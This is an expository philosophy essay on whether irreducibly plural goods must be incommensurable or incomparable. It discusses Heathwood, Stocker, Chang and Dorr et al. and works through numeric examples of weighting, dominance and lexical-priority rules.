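# Whether Irreducibly Plural Goods Must Be Incommensurable

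## What it means for goods to be plural and to lack a common measure

Value pluralism is the view that there are two or more irreducible goods, which are good in themselves and not because they contain or produce some other good. Knowledge, friendship and health are common candidates. Value monism is the view that there is only one basic good, or one feature that makes all good things good. The best-known monists are hedonists, who hold that the one good is pleasure. The dispute is at least as old as Plato's *Philebus*, which opens with one party arguing for pleasure and Socrates arguing for intelligence and knowledge. In *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Chris Heathwood (2015) points out that the two sides end by agreeing that the best life mixes both goods, and that neither worries about how to compare them. Many later philosophers have thought that irreducibly different goods share no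 common measure, and some have concluded that nobody can rank them, or that it makes no sense to aim at the greatest total.

In *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), Michael Stocker, a pluralist, imagines someone choosing between lying on a beach, which offers pleasure, and discussing philosophy, which offers a gain in understanding. Heathwood adds that the rest would be very pleasant, the gain in understanding would be modest, and the day would go better with the beach. But Heathwood thinks that asking whether a day contained more enjoyment or more understanding makes no more sense than asking whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. So one option seems better even though there seems to be no answer to which good there is more of. Stocker thinks an option can be better without having more of some common stuff, because people can ask which option makes for a better day. Other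 philosophers doubt that this is possible without some single value in the background.

### One good or several

Some good things are not irreducible goods. Money is good only for what it can buy. A happy life is good in itself, but its goodness comes from the good things in it, so it is not irreducible either.

Values are also distinct from the things that have them. An afternoon, an act, a career or a whole life is a bearer of value, and pleasure and understanding are among the values it may have. Miles Tucker shows in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* that counting bearers would make the dispute over pluralism trivial, because any sane theory implies that more than one life is good. Counting kinds of bearer would also make it trivial, because even a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only basic value, will say that some lives, some outcomes and some possible worlds are good.

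Heathwood's test avoids this by taking each thing that is good in itself, asking what makes it good, and counting the different answers. Enjoying a cup of coffee and enjoying finishing a logic proof are quite different pleasures, but a hedonist says that each is good because it is a pleasure. For the hedonist, the fact that the first is a pleasure of taste doesn't help explain why it is good. There is only one answer, so hedonism is a form of monism. Someone who thinks that pleasure and knowledge are both good in themselves would say that enjoying the coffee is good because it is a pleasure, and that a discovery is good because it is knowledge. That makes two answers, so the view is pluralist.

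Tucker argues persuasively that a monist cannot merge the two answers into one by saying that both things are good because they are "either pleasure or knowledge". A thing has an either-or property only because it has one of the two properties in it, so the explanation has to go on to say which one.

By this test, a long list of goods does not make a theory pluralist. Perfectionists, for example, may list many human excellences, but if each item is good because it is a human excellence, they are monists. The philosopher James Griffin lists accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, and natural law theorists have their own lists of basic goods. Such a list is pluralist if each item is good simply because of what it is, so that understanding is good because it is understanding. John Stuart Mill is a harder case, because he held that intellectual pleasures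 are more valuable than equally intense bodily ones. Heathwood would presumably count Mill as a monist, since both sorts are still good because they are pleasures. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), notes that others read Mill as believing in at least two goods.

Pluralism as described so far is a view about what makes things good, and it leaves open whether they are all good in the same sense. Aristotle compared goodness with whiteness, which is the same in snow and in white lead. An ordinary pluralist can think of pleasure and knowledge this way, as two goods that share one kind of goodness. Aristotle denied that honour, wisdom and pleasure share one kind of goodness, and radical pluralists agree. They hold that each irreducible good also has its own kind of goodness, with no general kind shared by all. Tucker calls the two views weak and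 strong pluralism, and counts Stocker and Isaiah Berlin among the strong pluralists.

One motive for the stronger view, radical pluralism, is that a better option does not always make up for what the worse one offered. Someone who takes a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one has missed nothing, but someone who rightly chooses the beach has still missed the philosophy. A radical pluralist can say that the day at the beach lacks a whole kind of value. But an ordinary pluralist can answer that it lacks understanding, which is reason enough for regret, so it isn't clear that radical pluralism is needed. Heathwood also wonders whether the radical view is coherent. If a friendship and an achievement both make a person's life better, they seem to share a general kind of goodness, namely making a life better. A radical pluralist has to explain why they don't.

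### No common unit, and no ranking at all

Two goods are incommensurable when no common unit measures the value of both. The idea comes from Greek geometry. As Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts, the Pythagoreans found that if the side of a square is 1, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal, which is the square root of 2. The diagonal is still longer than the side, as anyone can see. So in the very case that gave the idea its name, the two things lacked the kind of common measure that the Pythagoreans wanted, and ranking them was easy. (The real numbers, Chang adds, supply a scale for both lengths.)

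Claims that values lack a common measure also vary in scope. What Chang calls weak incommensurability is the claim that no single unit measures all values, which is enough to cast doubt on pricing everything in dollars. Strong incommensurability is the claim that no unit measures even the two values at stake in a given choice.

Two options are incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and they are not comparable in any other way. In an earlier essay, *Introduction*, Chang calls a relation positive if it states how two things do relate. "Better than" is positive, while "not better than" only rules something out. People usually assume that better, worse and equal are the only positive relations. Chang thinks there is a fourth, "on a par", which could hold between two very different artists when neither is more creative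 and they are not exactly equally creative.

Incomparability is a much stronger claim than incommensurability. Chang remarks that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Two instances of a single good, such as pleasure, can also be comparable without having a common measure. Franz Brentano thought it absurd to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied 127 times in intensity, would give a measure of the pleasure of hearing a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood points out that even if Brentano is right, one of the two pleasures may still be stronger.

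Every comparison also needs a respect in which to compare, which Chang calls a covering value. One rod is greater than another in length or in mass, never simply greater. Likewise, one option is better than another with respect to creativity, kindness, or contribution to a good life. On the beach, the person does better in pleasure and worse in understanding, and these two verdicts don't conflict. The choice depends on a wider covering value, such as how well the day goes. So anyone who claims that two options are incomparable must say in what respect. Sometimes the answer will show that the claim was empty. The number four and the colour blue can't be compared in tastiness, for example, because tastiness applies to neither, and nobody has to choose between them on that basis.

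Philosophers use these words differently. Chang counts six uses of "incommensurable". Berlin sometimes used it for values that nobody can fully realize together, as when learning of a spouse's affair ends a person's happiness. Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) did much to shape the debate, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The June 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* defines two things as incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. An earlier version used "incommensurable" only for abstract values and "incomparable" for particular bearers of value. Under the 2025 definition, two artists who are on a par are incommensurable yet comparable, while two goods related like the side and the diagonal of a square are not incommensurable, because one is plainly greater.

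### What four tasks require

Whether a missing unit is a problem depends on what someone is trying to do.

Ranking two options requires only an order. The person has to be able to say whether the beach would make for a better, worse or equally good day, but not by how much. Sometimes they don't even have to weigh one good against another, because one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A beach where the philosophers are also present might be such an option.

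**Finding a best option** also requires an order. One option must be at least as good as each of its rivals, but the rivals need not be comparable with one another. Maximizing means choosing the option ranked highest overall, though the word can misleadingly suggest a quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a standard theorem that if a person can rank a finite set of options completely and without circles, the options can be given numbers so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Three options might get 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 50 and 51, because only the order of the numbers matters. Someone who always chooses the option with the highest number is maximizing, even though the numbers do not count units of value.

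If the top options are incomparable, there may be no best one. Some theorists then use a weaker rule, which allows choosing any option that no other option is better than. Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better and they do not seem equal. Under the weaker rule, either career is a justified choice. The entry on incommensurable values follows Amartya Sen in calling this rule "maximization" and the stronger rule of choosing the best option "optimization".

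**Weighing risks** is where an order stops being enough. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives an expected value. Suppose that one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only record an order, 10 would do just as well as 5 for the top outcome. Now the averages are 3 and 5, and the verdict has flipped. Expected value makes sense only if the distances between outcomes mean something. (An order is still enough when one gamble turns out at least as well as another whatever happens.)

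Such distances can come from choices among gambles, a method used by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The entry on decision theory gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until they don't care which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have the values 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, where 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F, but the ratios between the gaps stay fixed. This procedure doesn't require the three holidays to contain different amounts of one ingredient, but it does require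 the person to be able to rank the gambles.

**Adding across persons** requires still more. Suppose that Anna and Ben both have the preferences just described, with values of 0, 3/4 and 1. One of them can go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. Either way the total is 1.75. But multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten would represent his preferences equally well. Sending Anna to Cardiff and Ben to Bangkok would then give 1 + 7.5 = 8.5, and swapping them would give 0.75 + 10 = 10.75. Their preferences don't settle which figures are right, because Ben's would be the same whether he loved Cardiff or merely found it the least bad option.

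The sum requires a unit that means the same for both people. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, everyone's numbers may be multiplied only by the same factor. They need not share a zero, because adding a constant to Ben's numbers raises both totals equally and doesn't change their order. With a shared unit, the utilitarian rule of choosing the largest sum of welfare makes sense for a fixed group of people. Other rules require less information. For example, a planner who wants to make the worst-off person as well off as possible needs to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much.

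Aggregation means adding goods across kinds, times or persons into one total. Monism does not supply a shared unit for adding across persons. A hedonist who thinks that only pleasure is good still has to say how Anna's pleasure compares in size with Ben's.

### Four positions

How many goods there are, then, is a separate question from whether options can always be compared. Even for pleasure alone, Ole Martin Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, separates the question of whether all pleasures share a single quality from the question of whether they all fit on one scale. Since there may be one good or many, and options may or may not always be comparable, there are four possible positions.

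Jeremy Bentham held that all values are quantities of pleasure, and that people should maximize pleasure. G. E. Moore believed in several goods, including personal affection and the appreciation of beauty, and compared them by how much goodness each has. Mason calls Moore a monist at the deepest level because Moore thought that goodness is a single property, but Moore is an ordinary pluralist by Heathwood's test. Berlin thought that goods such as liberty and equality conflict at the most basic level, and accepted that there may be no reasoned way to choose between them.

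The remaining position is that there is only one good, yet some options are incomparable. This sounds odd but is not obviously incoherent. Chang takes the idea from Mill. If pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, the lazy pleasure of lying in the sun and the sharp pleasure of good news might be incomparable even though both are pleasures. Each cell of the table has defenders, although Chang defends only the possibility of this view and does not hold it.

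| | Options always comparable | Some options incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| **One good** | Bentham: every value is an amount of pleasure | Chang's suggestion from Mill: pleasures differ in quality as well as amount |
| **Several irreducible goods** | Moore: different goods compare by how much goodness each has | Berlin: liberty and equality can conflict with no reasoned way to choose |

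## Why plurality alone does not rule out a ranking

As Heathwood describes the debate over pluralism, some monists argue that if goods were plural, some choices between them could never be justified. Since they think a justified choice is always possible, they conclude that there is only one good. Some pluralists argue that practical life is too complicated for all options to be comparable, so there must be several goods. Both groups assume that options are incomparable if, and only if, goods are plural. Chang rejects the idea that a single good would make everything comparable. The monist's argument depends on the converse, that several goods would make some options incomparable, and the usual case for that claim has a gap.

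### From different goods to incomparable values

Heathwood sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. Enjoyment and understanding are different kinds of thing, and each is good in itself.
2. It makes no sense to ask whether yesterday contained more enjoyment or more understanding.
3. So nobody can compare the value of yesterday's enjoyment with the value of yesterday's understanding.

The inference from plurality to incommensurability gets much of its appeal from the contrast between comparing amounts of one good and comparing different goods. We can ask whether someone enjoyed Monday more than Tuesday, and if they did, Monday's enjoyment seems to have been more valuable. We can't say in the same way whether someone had more enjoyment than understanding, so it can seem that we can't compare the values of the two either.

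The second premise is plausible, but it concerns amounts of the goods, while the conclusion concerns amounts of value. Two things can fail to compare in one respect and still compare in another. For example, it makes no sense to ask whether a household bought more electricity or more haircuts last month, but we can ask which cost more. This analogy doesn't show that goods have anything like a price.

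More of a good does not always mean more value, even when only one good is involved. Chang points out, for example, that a person can be too friendly. So the argument needs a further premise, that the values of two things are comparable only if the amounts of the goods in them are. Pluralism doesn't supply that premise, because it is a view about what makes things good, not about how good they are.

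### Two goods under four rules

A small example shows how much pluralism leaves open. Suppose enjoyment and understanding are the only goods, and someone can spend a day in one of four ways. The first number is the amount of enjoyment and the second the amount of understanding.

- A: (3, 1)
- B: (1, 3)
- C: (1, 1)
- D: (9, 0)

The example assumes that each good can be measured on its own scale, which Brentano's remark about cigars and Beethoven gives some reason to doubt. It does not assume any rate of exchange between enjoyment and understanding.

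Dominance gives a partial ranking. A is better than C because it has more enjoyment and just as much understanding. B is also better than C, since it has more understanding and just as much enjoyment. But dominance doesn't rank A against B, and it doesn't rank D against any of the others, because D has the most enjoyment and the least understanding.

A fixed weight gives a complete ranking. If enjoyment has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and understanding has the rest, the value of a day is *w* × enjoyment + (1 − *w*) × understanding. Then A is worth 1 + 2*w*, B is worth 3 − 2*w*, C is worth 1 and D is worth 9*w*. A ranks above B exactly when *w* is greater than 1/2. The weight also creates a common unit. If *w* is 0.6, for example, one unit of enjoyment is worth one and a half units of understanding. D's rank depends heavily on the weight, since D comes first whenever *w* is above 3/11 and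 last whenever *w* is below 1/9.

**Lexical priority** also gives a complete ranking, and it does so without a common unit. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If enjoyment has priority, the order is D, A, B, C. If understanding has priority, it is B, A, C, D. The two goods have no rate of exchange, because no gain in the second, however large, makes up for even the smallest loss in the first. If both goods vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers can reproduce the ranking. Each level of the first good would need its own stretch of the number line, and there are more levels than separate stretches.

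A range of weights leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, and one day is better than another only if it scores higher at every acceptable weight. A scores 1.8 at one end of the range and 2.2 at the other, while B scores 2.2 and 1.8, so neither is better. They aren't equally good either, since they tie at only one acceptable weight. D scores between 3.6 and 5.4, so it is better than both.

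| Rule | Ranking | Every pair ranked? | Common unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance alone | A and B above C, nothing else | No | No |
| Fixed weight of 0.6 | D, A, B, C | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical priority for enjoyment | D, A, B, C | Yes | No |
| Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 | D, then A and B (unranked), then C | No | No |

The two goods are equally irreducible in every row, so their plurality can't determine whether the options are comparable or whether the goods share a unit. Both depend on how the goods combine.

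A view that uses a fixed weight is still pluralist by Heathwood's test, because the enjoyment and the understanding in a day are still what make it good. Someone might object that the fixed weight makes the view monist, since every day now has an amount of a single thing, the weighted score. But the score only measures how good a day is.

### How far dominance goes

All four rules put A and B above C. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz think any systematic pluralist should accept at least this much, and they defend dominance, which they call Strong Pareto. They define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds.

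One of Chang's counterexamples is that more pleasure might make a life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz imagine a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another that scores 100 and 50. They reply that if the second is worse because it is lopsided, then balance is itself a dimension of value. If the score for balance is minus twice the gap between the other two scores, the lives score (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100), and the second no longer dominates the first. Chang also suggests that a philosopher can have too much of some talent. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if there is an ideal amount, the real dimension is closeness to that amount.

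This reply works, but it makes dominance less informative, because we can't apply it until we have the full list of dimensions. If we add the same score for balance to the example above, A becomes (3, 1, −4) and C becomes (1, 1, 0), and A no longer dominates C. (Balance can matter without being a dimension. If we add up the square roots of the scores, (49, 49) beats (100, 0) by 14 to 10, and dominance still holds. But this requires a scale with a meaningful zero for each dimension, and a way of comparing scores across dimensions.)

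Hedden and Muñoz also propose, as a working hypothesis, that the comparisons along the relevant dimensions fix the overall comparison. This hypothesis, which they call Dimensionalism, does not guarantee a complete ranking. All four rules in the example are compatible with it, because it does not specify how the overall comparison depends on the dimensions.

They do warn against one tempting way of getting more rankings, which is to ignore any dimension along which two options are incomparable. Suppose that a journalist's life is incomparable both with a philosopher's life and with a slightly better philosopher's life, and that three plans would give three people these lives:

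| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Journalist | Better philosopher | Philosopher |
| Second person | Philosopher | Journalist | Better philosopher |
| Third person | Better philosopher | Philosopher | Journalist |

Only the third person's lives under Plans 1 and 2 are comparable, and that person does better under Plan 1. If we ignore the other two people, Plan 1 is better than Plan 2. By the same reasoning, Plan 2 is better than Plan 3 and Plan 3 is better than Plan 1, so the ranking is circular. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that incomparability along one dimension can count in favour of incomparability overall. So a pluralist can't eliminate incomparability by considering only the respects in which the options are comparable.

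### Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi

Many philosophers have thought that some options are too different to compare. Thomas Nagel sorted values into six types, including rights, utility and private commitments, and used the differences between them to explain moral dilemmas. Raz held that a novel and a war film may be incomparable because they belong to different genres.

Chang's objection applies to all such views. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because music and the visual arts call for such different qualities. Chang then introduces Talentlessi, a very bad painter who has the same qualities as Michelangelo, such as technical skill, but to a feeble degree. If the difference in kind made Mozart incomparable with Michelangelo, it would make him incomparable with Talentlessi too. But Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi. Chang calls Mozart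 and Michelangelo "notable" bearers of creativity and Talentlessi a "nominal" one, and thinks a notable bearer of a value always ranks above a nominal one. Heathwood's example is that understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop.

A defender of incomparability could treat these cases as exceptions, but Chang expects that to be ad hoc. The defender could instead appeal to how well each artist displays the qualities, but Chang replies that this is no longer an argument from difference in kind. That reply seems right, but the defender can still hold that some pairs are incomparable. For example, with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B remain unranked, although D is better than B even though D offers only enjoyment and B offers mostly understanding. So cases like Talentlessi show that a difference in kind is not enough for incomparability, but they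 leave open whether Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

Chang has a further argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. She imagines a series of painters that starts with Talentlessi and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and such a small improvement surely can't make a painter incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable. So Mozart is comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. This is known as the chaining argument, and in later work Chang uses it to argue that the two artists are on a par.

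The weak point is the claim about small steps. Suppose the acceptable weights on enjoyment run from 0.4 to 0.6, and B, which is (1, 3), is compared with days that have 1 unit of understanding and increasing amounts of enjoyment. B is better than (2.3, 1) on every acceptable weight. But (2.4, 1) scores higher than B when the weight is 0.6 and lower when it is 0.4, so the two are unranked. Adding a tenth of a unit of enjoyment has turned a comparable pair into an unranked one. The example shows that the claim about small steps needs a defence, though not that values really work this way.

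*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) compares the argument to the sorites paradox, in which someone reasons that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and ends up calling a single grain a heap. Elson argues that Chang's defence against this comparison misses one way the chain could be a sorites, and that this possibility explains why the claim about small steps seems so plausible. The example above suggests how this might work. If it is vague which weights are acceptable, nobody can point to the step where comparability ends, and each step looks harmless.

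### Goodness as a common currency

Another argument for comparability starts with Heathwood's suggestion that if some enjoyment is good, there is a fact about how good it is, so it has some quantity of value. The same goes for some understanding. Both are quantities of value, and any two quantities of the same thing are either equal or one is greater. So an ordinary pluralist, who thinks that enjoyment and understanding share one kind of goodness, seems committed to saying that they are always comparable.

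This argument may assume what it sets out to prove. Saying that a thing has a specific quantity of value already implies that it is better than, worse than or equal to every other thing. A pluralist could answer that goodness comes in degrees that are only partly ordered. Amartya Sen thought this about economic inequality, which he saw as a single idea with several aspects. If one distribution of income is more unequal than another in some respects but less in others, there may be no answer to which is more unequal overall. If that is possible for inequality, it is unclear why it should be impossible for goodness.

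Radical pluralists can instead say that enjoyment has enjoyment-value and understanding has understanding-value, so the two are not quantities of the same thing. Heathwood points out that there might still be a more general value that covers both. To secure incomparability, radical pluralists have to deny that there is any such value, and Heathwood doubts that this denial is coherent. They would also have to explain why understanding relativity is better than a lick of a lollipop. It has to be better in some respect, and neither enjoyment-value nor understanding-value seems to be the right one.

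Chris Kelly (2008), whose argument Heathwood reports, argues that values would be comparable even if radical pluralism were true. If something is good, we have reason to want it in proportion to how good it is, whatever kind of value it has. Any two desires can be compared in strength, so we can compare the value of any two goods by asking how strongly each deserves to be wanted.

The first step already seems to favour comparability. If understanding has a kind of goodness all its own, it isn't obvious that its degree of goodness merits any particular strength of desire compared with enjoyment. Even if any two actual desires can be compared in strength, each good might merit a range of strengths rather than exactly one. Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values, is of this sort. It holds that one thing is better than another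 if we are rationally required to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if we are rationally permitted to prefer either. One person may then want A more and another B more without either making a mistake. Kelly's argument needs a reason to think that merited desire never allows such a range.

### Small improvements

Today's leading argument for incomparability starts from the effect of a small improvement, not from the plurality of goods. Suppose that neither career is better in Raz's choice between law and the clarinet. Paying the clarinettist ten dollars more would improve that career without making it better than the legal one. But if the two careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, so they are not equally good either.

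These premises don't specify how many goods there are. The entry on incommensurable values traces earlier versions of the argument to decision theorists in the 1950s, who were discussing preferences rather than goods. Plurality doesn't make the premises true either. If each good has a fixed weight of 1/2, A and B are equally good, and raising A to (3.1, 1) makes it better than B. If the weights can range from 0.4 to 0.6, the same improvement leaves the two unranked. Both cases involve two goods, but only the second matches the example of the two careers.

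Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that one career is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. Chang thinks the two may still be comparable by being on a par, and Griffin by being roughly equal. Others think that one of the three usual relations does hold, but that it is vague which one.

### The logic of "better"

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue from the logic of comparative words such as "better", "healthier" and "funnier" that if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. The condition excludes cases like the height of the square root of two, which isn't tall to any degree. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use "incomparable" more broadly than Chang does, and would call two careers incomparable even if the careers were on a par.

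Dorr and colleagues first appeal to an inference that everyone seems to accept: if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. But if the two papers could be incomparable, the premise might be true and the conclusion false, so the inference would be a mistake. Perhaps people just hear "not as good as" in a stronger sense than its literal one, but Dorr and colleagues reply that this doesn't happen with other relations. Nobody concludes from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor. They also suggest that using "as good as" doesn't always presuppose that the two things are comparable, since "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A−" sounds fine even when we have no idea whether the papers are comparable.

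Their second argument relies on a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. If one career is good and another is not, the first is better. Now suppose that a legal career is incomparable with each of two clarinet careers that differ by ten dollars in pay. Then it can't be that one clarinet career is good and the other is not. If the legal career were good, it would be better than the clarinet career that isn't good. If it were not good, the good clarinet career would be better than it. Either way, the legal career would be comparable with one of the clarinet careers, which contradicts the supposition.

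But nothing seems special about this pair. If ten dollars makes no difference here, we should be able to find a legal career that is incomparable with each of the next two clarinet careers, and so on along the whole range of salaries. Then either all the careers are good or none of them is, which is absurd. A defender of incomparability could say that careers on opposite sides of the line between good and not good are never incomparable. But the same argument applies to "very good" and "one of the best", and Dorr and colleagues think it would be ad hoc to make an exception at every such line.

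*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparability against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. The earlier range of weights illustrates how the principle might fail. Suppose a good day is one that is better than (2, 2), which scores 2 on every weight. A day of (3.6, 1) scores between 2.04 and 2.56, so it is good. B scores between 1.8 and 2.2, so it is not better than (2, 2) and is not good. Yet the good day is not better than B, because B scores higher when the weight is 0.4.

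Dorr and colleagues would presumably answer that B is only *not definitely* good. They think that people who find two options incomparable are usually noticing that it is vague which is better. When people say of a borderline case that "he isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either", they mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. On this view, one exact weight is correct, but it is vague which. Strong Monotonicity holds on each exact weight: whenever B is not good, the other day is better than B. So the disagreement is about whether there is a correct weight at all. The vagueness view has the advantage that it preserves inferences people make all the time. Its drawback is that some exact exchange rate between enjoyment and understanding must be correct, though Dorr and colleagues answer that this is no stranger than the idea that one cent can make the difference between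 a good career and one that is not good.

Neither answer bears on how many goods there are. A pluralist can accept everything Dorr and colleagues say and conclude that enjoyment and understanding are two goods whose instances can always be ranked. The argument requires a word to keep the same meaning throughout, and Dorr and colleagues agree that a seminar is neither longer nor shorter than Fifth Avenue, because "long" means one thing for time and another for space. Radical pluralists could still resist the argument by saying that "good" likewise has a different meaning for each good. But people say that a day at the beach would be better than a day of philosophy, and they seem to mean one thing by "better".

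## Stocker: comparing different goods without measuring them

Stocker starts from the fact that people compare very different goods every day. *Plural and Conflicting Values* argues that plural values, and conflicts between them, are a common and mostly unproblematic part of choosing, and that ethics can still be rational. Stocker agrees that goods such as pleasure and understanding have no common unit, but doesn't think comparing them requires one.

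### A day well spent

In the choice between lying on the beach and discussing philosophy, Stocker grants that it may seem a mystery how anyone could compare the pleasure and the understanding directly. As Mason's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, Stocker's alternative goes roughly like this:

1. Fix on a "higher-level synthesizing category", which is a respect in which both options can do well or badly. Stocker suggests a more pleasing day, or a day that is better spent.
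2. Ask which option does better in that respect.
3. Choose on the basis of the answer.

None of these steps requires deciding how much pleasure is worth how much understanding. Someone who has worked all week without a break might judge that the day would be better spent at the beach, while someone whose friends leave town tomorrow might judge that it would be better spent in the discussion. Both are judging whole days, including how the parts of a day fit together, and they rank the days without using a common unit of value.

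The first step matters because the two categories Stocker suggests may favour different options. An afternoon of hard argument, for example, could make a day less pleasing but better spent. Someone who isn't sure which category to use can ask a more general question, and for Stocker the most general one is which option is better. Stocker holds that goodness is the highest synthesizing category, and that lesser goods are "constitutive means" to it. A constitutive means is a part of what it leads to rather than a cause of it, as a well-played slow movement is part of a good performance.

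Mason asks how a category determines the weight of each good within it. A martini just is a certain proportion of gin and vermouth, but if we stipulated the proportions of a well-spent day, they wouldn't explain why the beach is better. Stocker considers it a philosophical prejudice to think that rational judgement must be quantitative, so he sees no need to explain how people form and use these categories. That is a fair answer to someone who demands a formula, but someone could also want an explanation that isn't quantitative.

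Chang explains a little more about her covering values, which work in much the same way. Suppose someone is weighing their own interests against a duty to help a distant innocent victim. Chang argues that how much the distance matters depends on what is at issue in the choice. So the values and circumstances don't fix the weights by themselves, and "what matters" in the choice must have some content of its own. This explains why people have to settle on a category first, but not how the category yields particular weights.

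### Whether the category is a supervalue

Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether Stocker's categories, or the super-scale that Griffin proposes, are anything more than a value property under another name. Blum (2023) raises a similar worry in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*. Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one with slightly more feeling for it. The department should hire the original candidate, who has more philosophical talent. It should go by philosophical talent and not musical talent, presumably because that is the best way, all things considered, to fill a post in philosophy. Blum thinks that asking for reasons like this leads to one value that covers all the others, which invites the charge of monism in disguise. Chang doubts that there is such a value, but Stocker accepts that goodness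 is one, so the charge applies directly to Stocker.

Stocker answers that such a view is monist in name only. Mason gives the example of a theory that says well-being is the only value, which isn't really monist if "well-being" is just shorthand for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on. In an exchange with the philosopher Thomas Hurka, Stocker (1996) adds that any collection of items falls under some general heading, even if that heading is only "thing". So neither the fact that all goods fall under "good" nor the fact that a theory can rank them shows that there is only one value.

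We can test this answer by asking whether the goodness of the day explains the goodness of what it contains, or the reverse. If understanding is good only because it improves the day, then the goodness of the day is more basic, and Stocker is a monist after all. If the day is good because it contains understanding and pleasure in a suitable combination, then those two goods are basic and the category only brings them together. (Stocker's phrase "constitutive means" is unfortunate, because means usually get their value from their ends.) Stocker doesn't have to accept the monist reading. A happy life is good because of the good things in it, and that doesn't make it a supervalue. So an ordinary pluralist can use synthesizing categories without becoming a monist.

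These comparisons are more awkward for a radical pluralist, as Tucker takes Stocker to be. If pleasure and understanding can both make a day better spent, they seem to share the general kind of goodness that radical pluralists deny. Heathwood raises the suspicion against radical pluralists in particular, and it is a serious worry for them. It isn't clear that Stocker can keep both the comparisons and radical pluralism.

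### Rational regret

One of Stocker's arguments that goods are plural starts from the regret people feel after choosing correctly. Johnson (1996), commenting on Stocker's exchange with Hurka, explains that this regret is puzzling because, if choosing the worse option would have been irrational, someone who regrets not choosing it regrets not having done something irrational. Stocker answers that the worse option was better in some way. People who rightly choose the beach can regret missing the discussion because their day lacks understanding. Stocker argues that with only one good, "the better option lacks nothing that would be made good by the lesser". For example, it makes no sense for someone who rightly chose a large milkshake to regret not having the medium one.

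Stocker limits the argument to cases in which someone could have taken the other option, believes that they should not have, and still rationally regrets not taking it. Regret that the best option wasn't better doesn't require plural values. Stocker doesn't think weakness of will requires them either, although David Wiggins and Martha Nussbaum do. Someone who believes that only pleasure is good might still take a less pleasant option because it is unusual, since they can be charmed by a feature without valuing it.

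Hurka is a pluralist too, but thinks this argument for pluralism fails. As Hooker (1996) explains, Hurka calls choices like the one between milkshakes "inclusion cases". Someone who chooses pleasures X and Y together over X alone hasn't missed X. But suppose we can give either five units of pleasure to Anna or ten to Ben. We should give Ben the ten. Ben's pleasure doesn't contain Anna's, so we can regret that Anna gets nothing, even if pleasure is the only good. Hurka (1996) concludes that the good we regret losing must be a different *instance* from the one we chose, but need not be a different *kind* of good. The same can be true when one person chooses between pleasures at two times, or between the pleasure of eating bagels and the pleasure of discussing philosophy.

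Mason objects that Anna's loss is not a moral loss. For a hedonist, pleasure matters morally no matter whose it is, and there is more of it than there would otherwise have been. We may feel sorry for Anna, but Stocker meant regret that something of moral value is missing. Mason allows that people may confuse the two sorts of regret, in which case Hurka has explained what needed explaining. Blum adds that a hedonist can regret being in a situation where someone has to go without, but not the choice itself.

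This objection assumes that a monist may regret only what lowers the total. Hurka thinks we should care about each good in proportion to its value. On this view, the total settles what we should do, but our feelings can still respond to each good separately. We should be more pleased about Ben's ten units than sorry about Anna's five, but still somewhat sorry. An example from Brook (1996) makes this plausible. Harold can save either five children or two others from a burning house. He saves the five and regrets the deaths of the two. It would be strange to say that Harold's regret is not moral regret, or that it requires two kinds of good.

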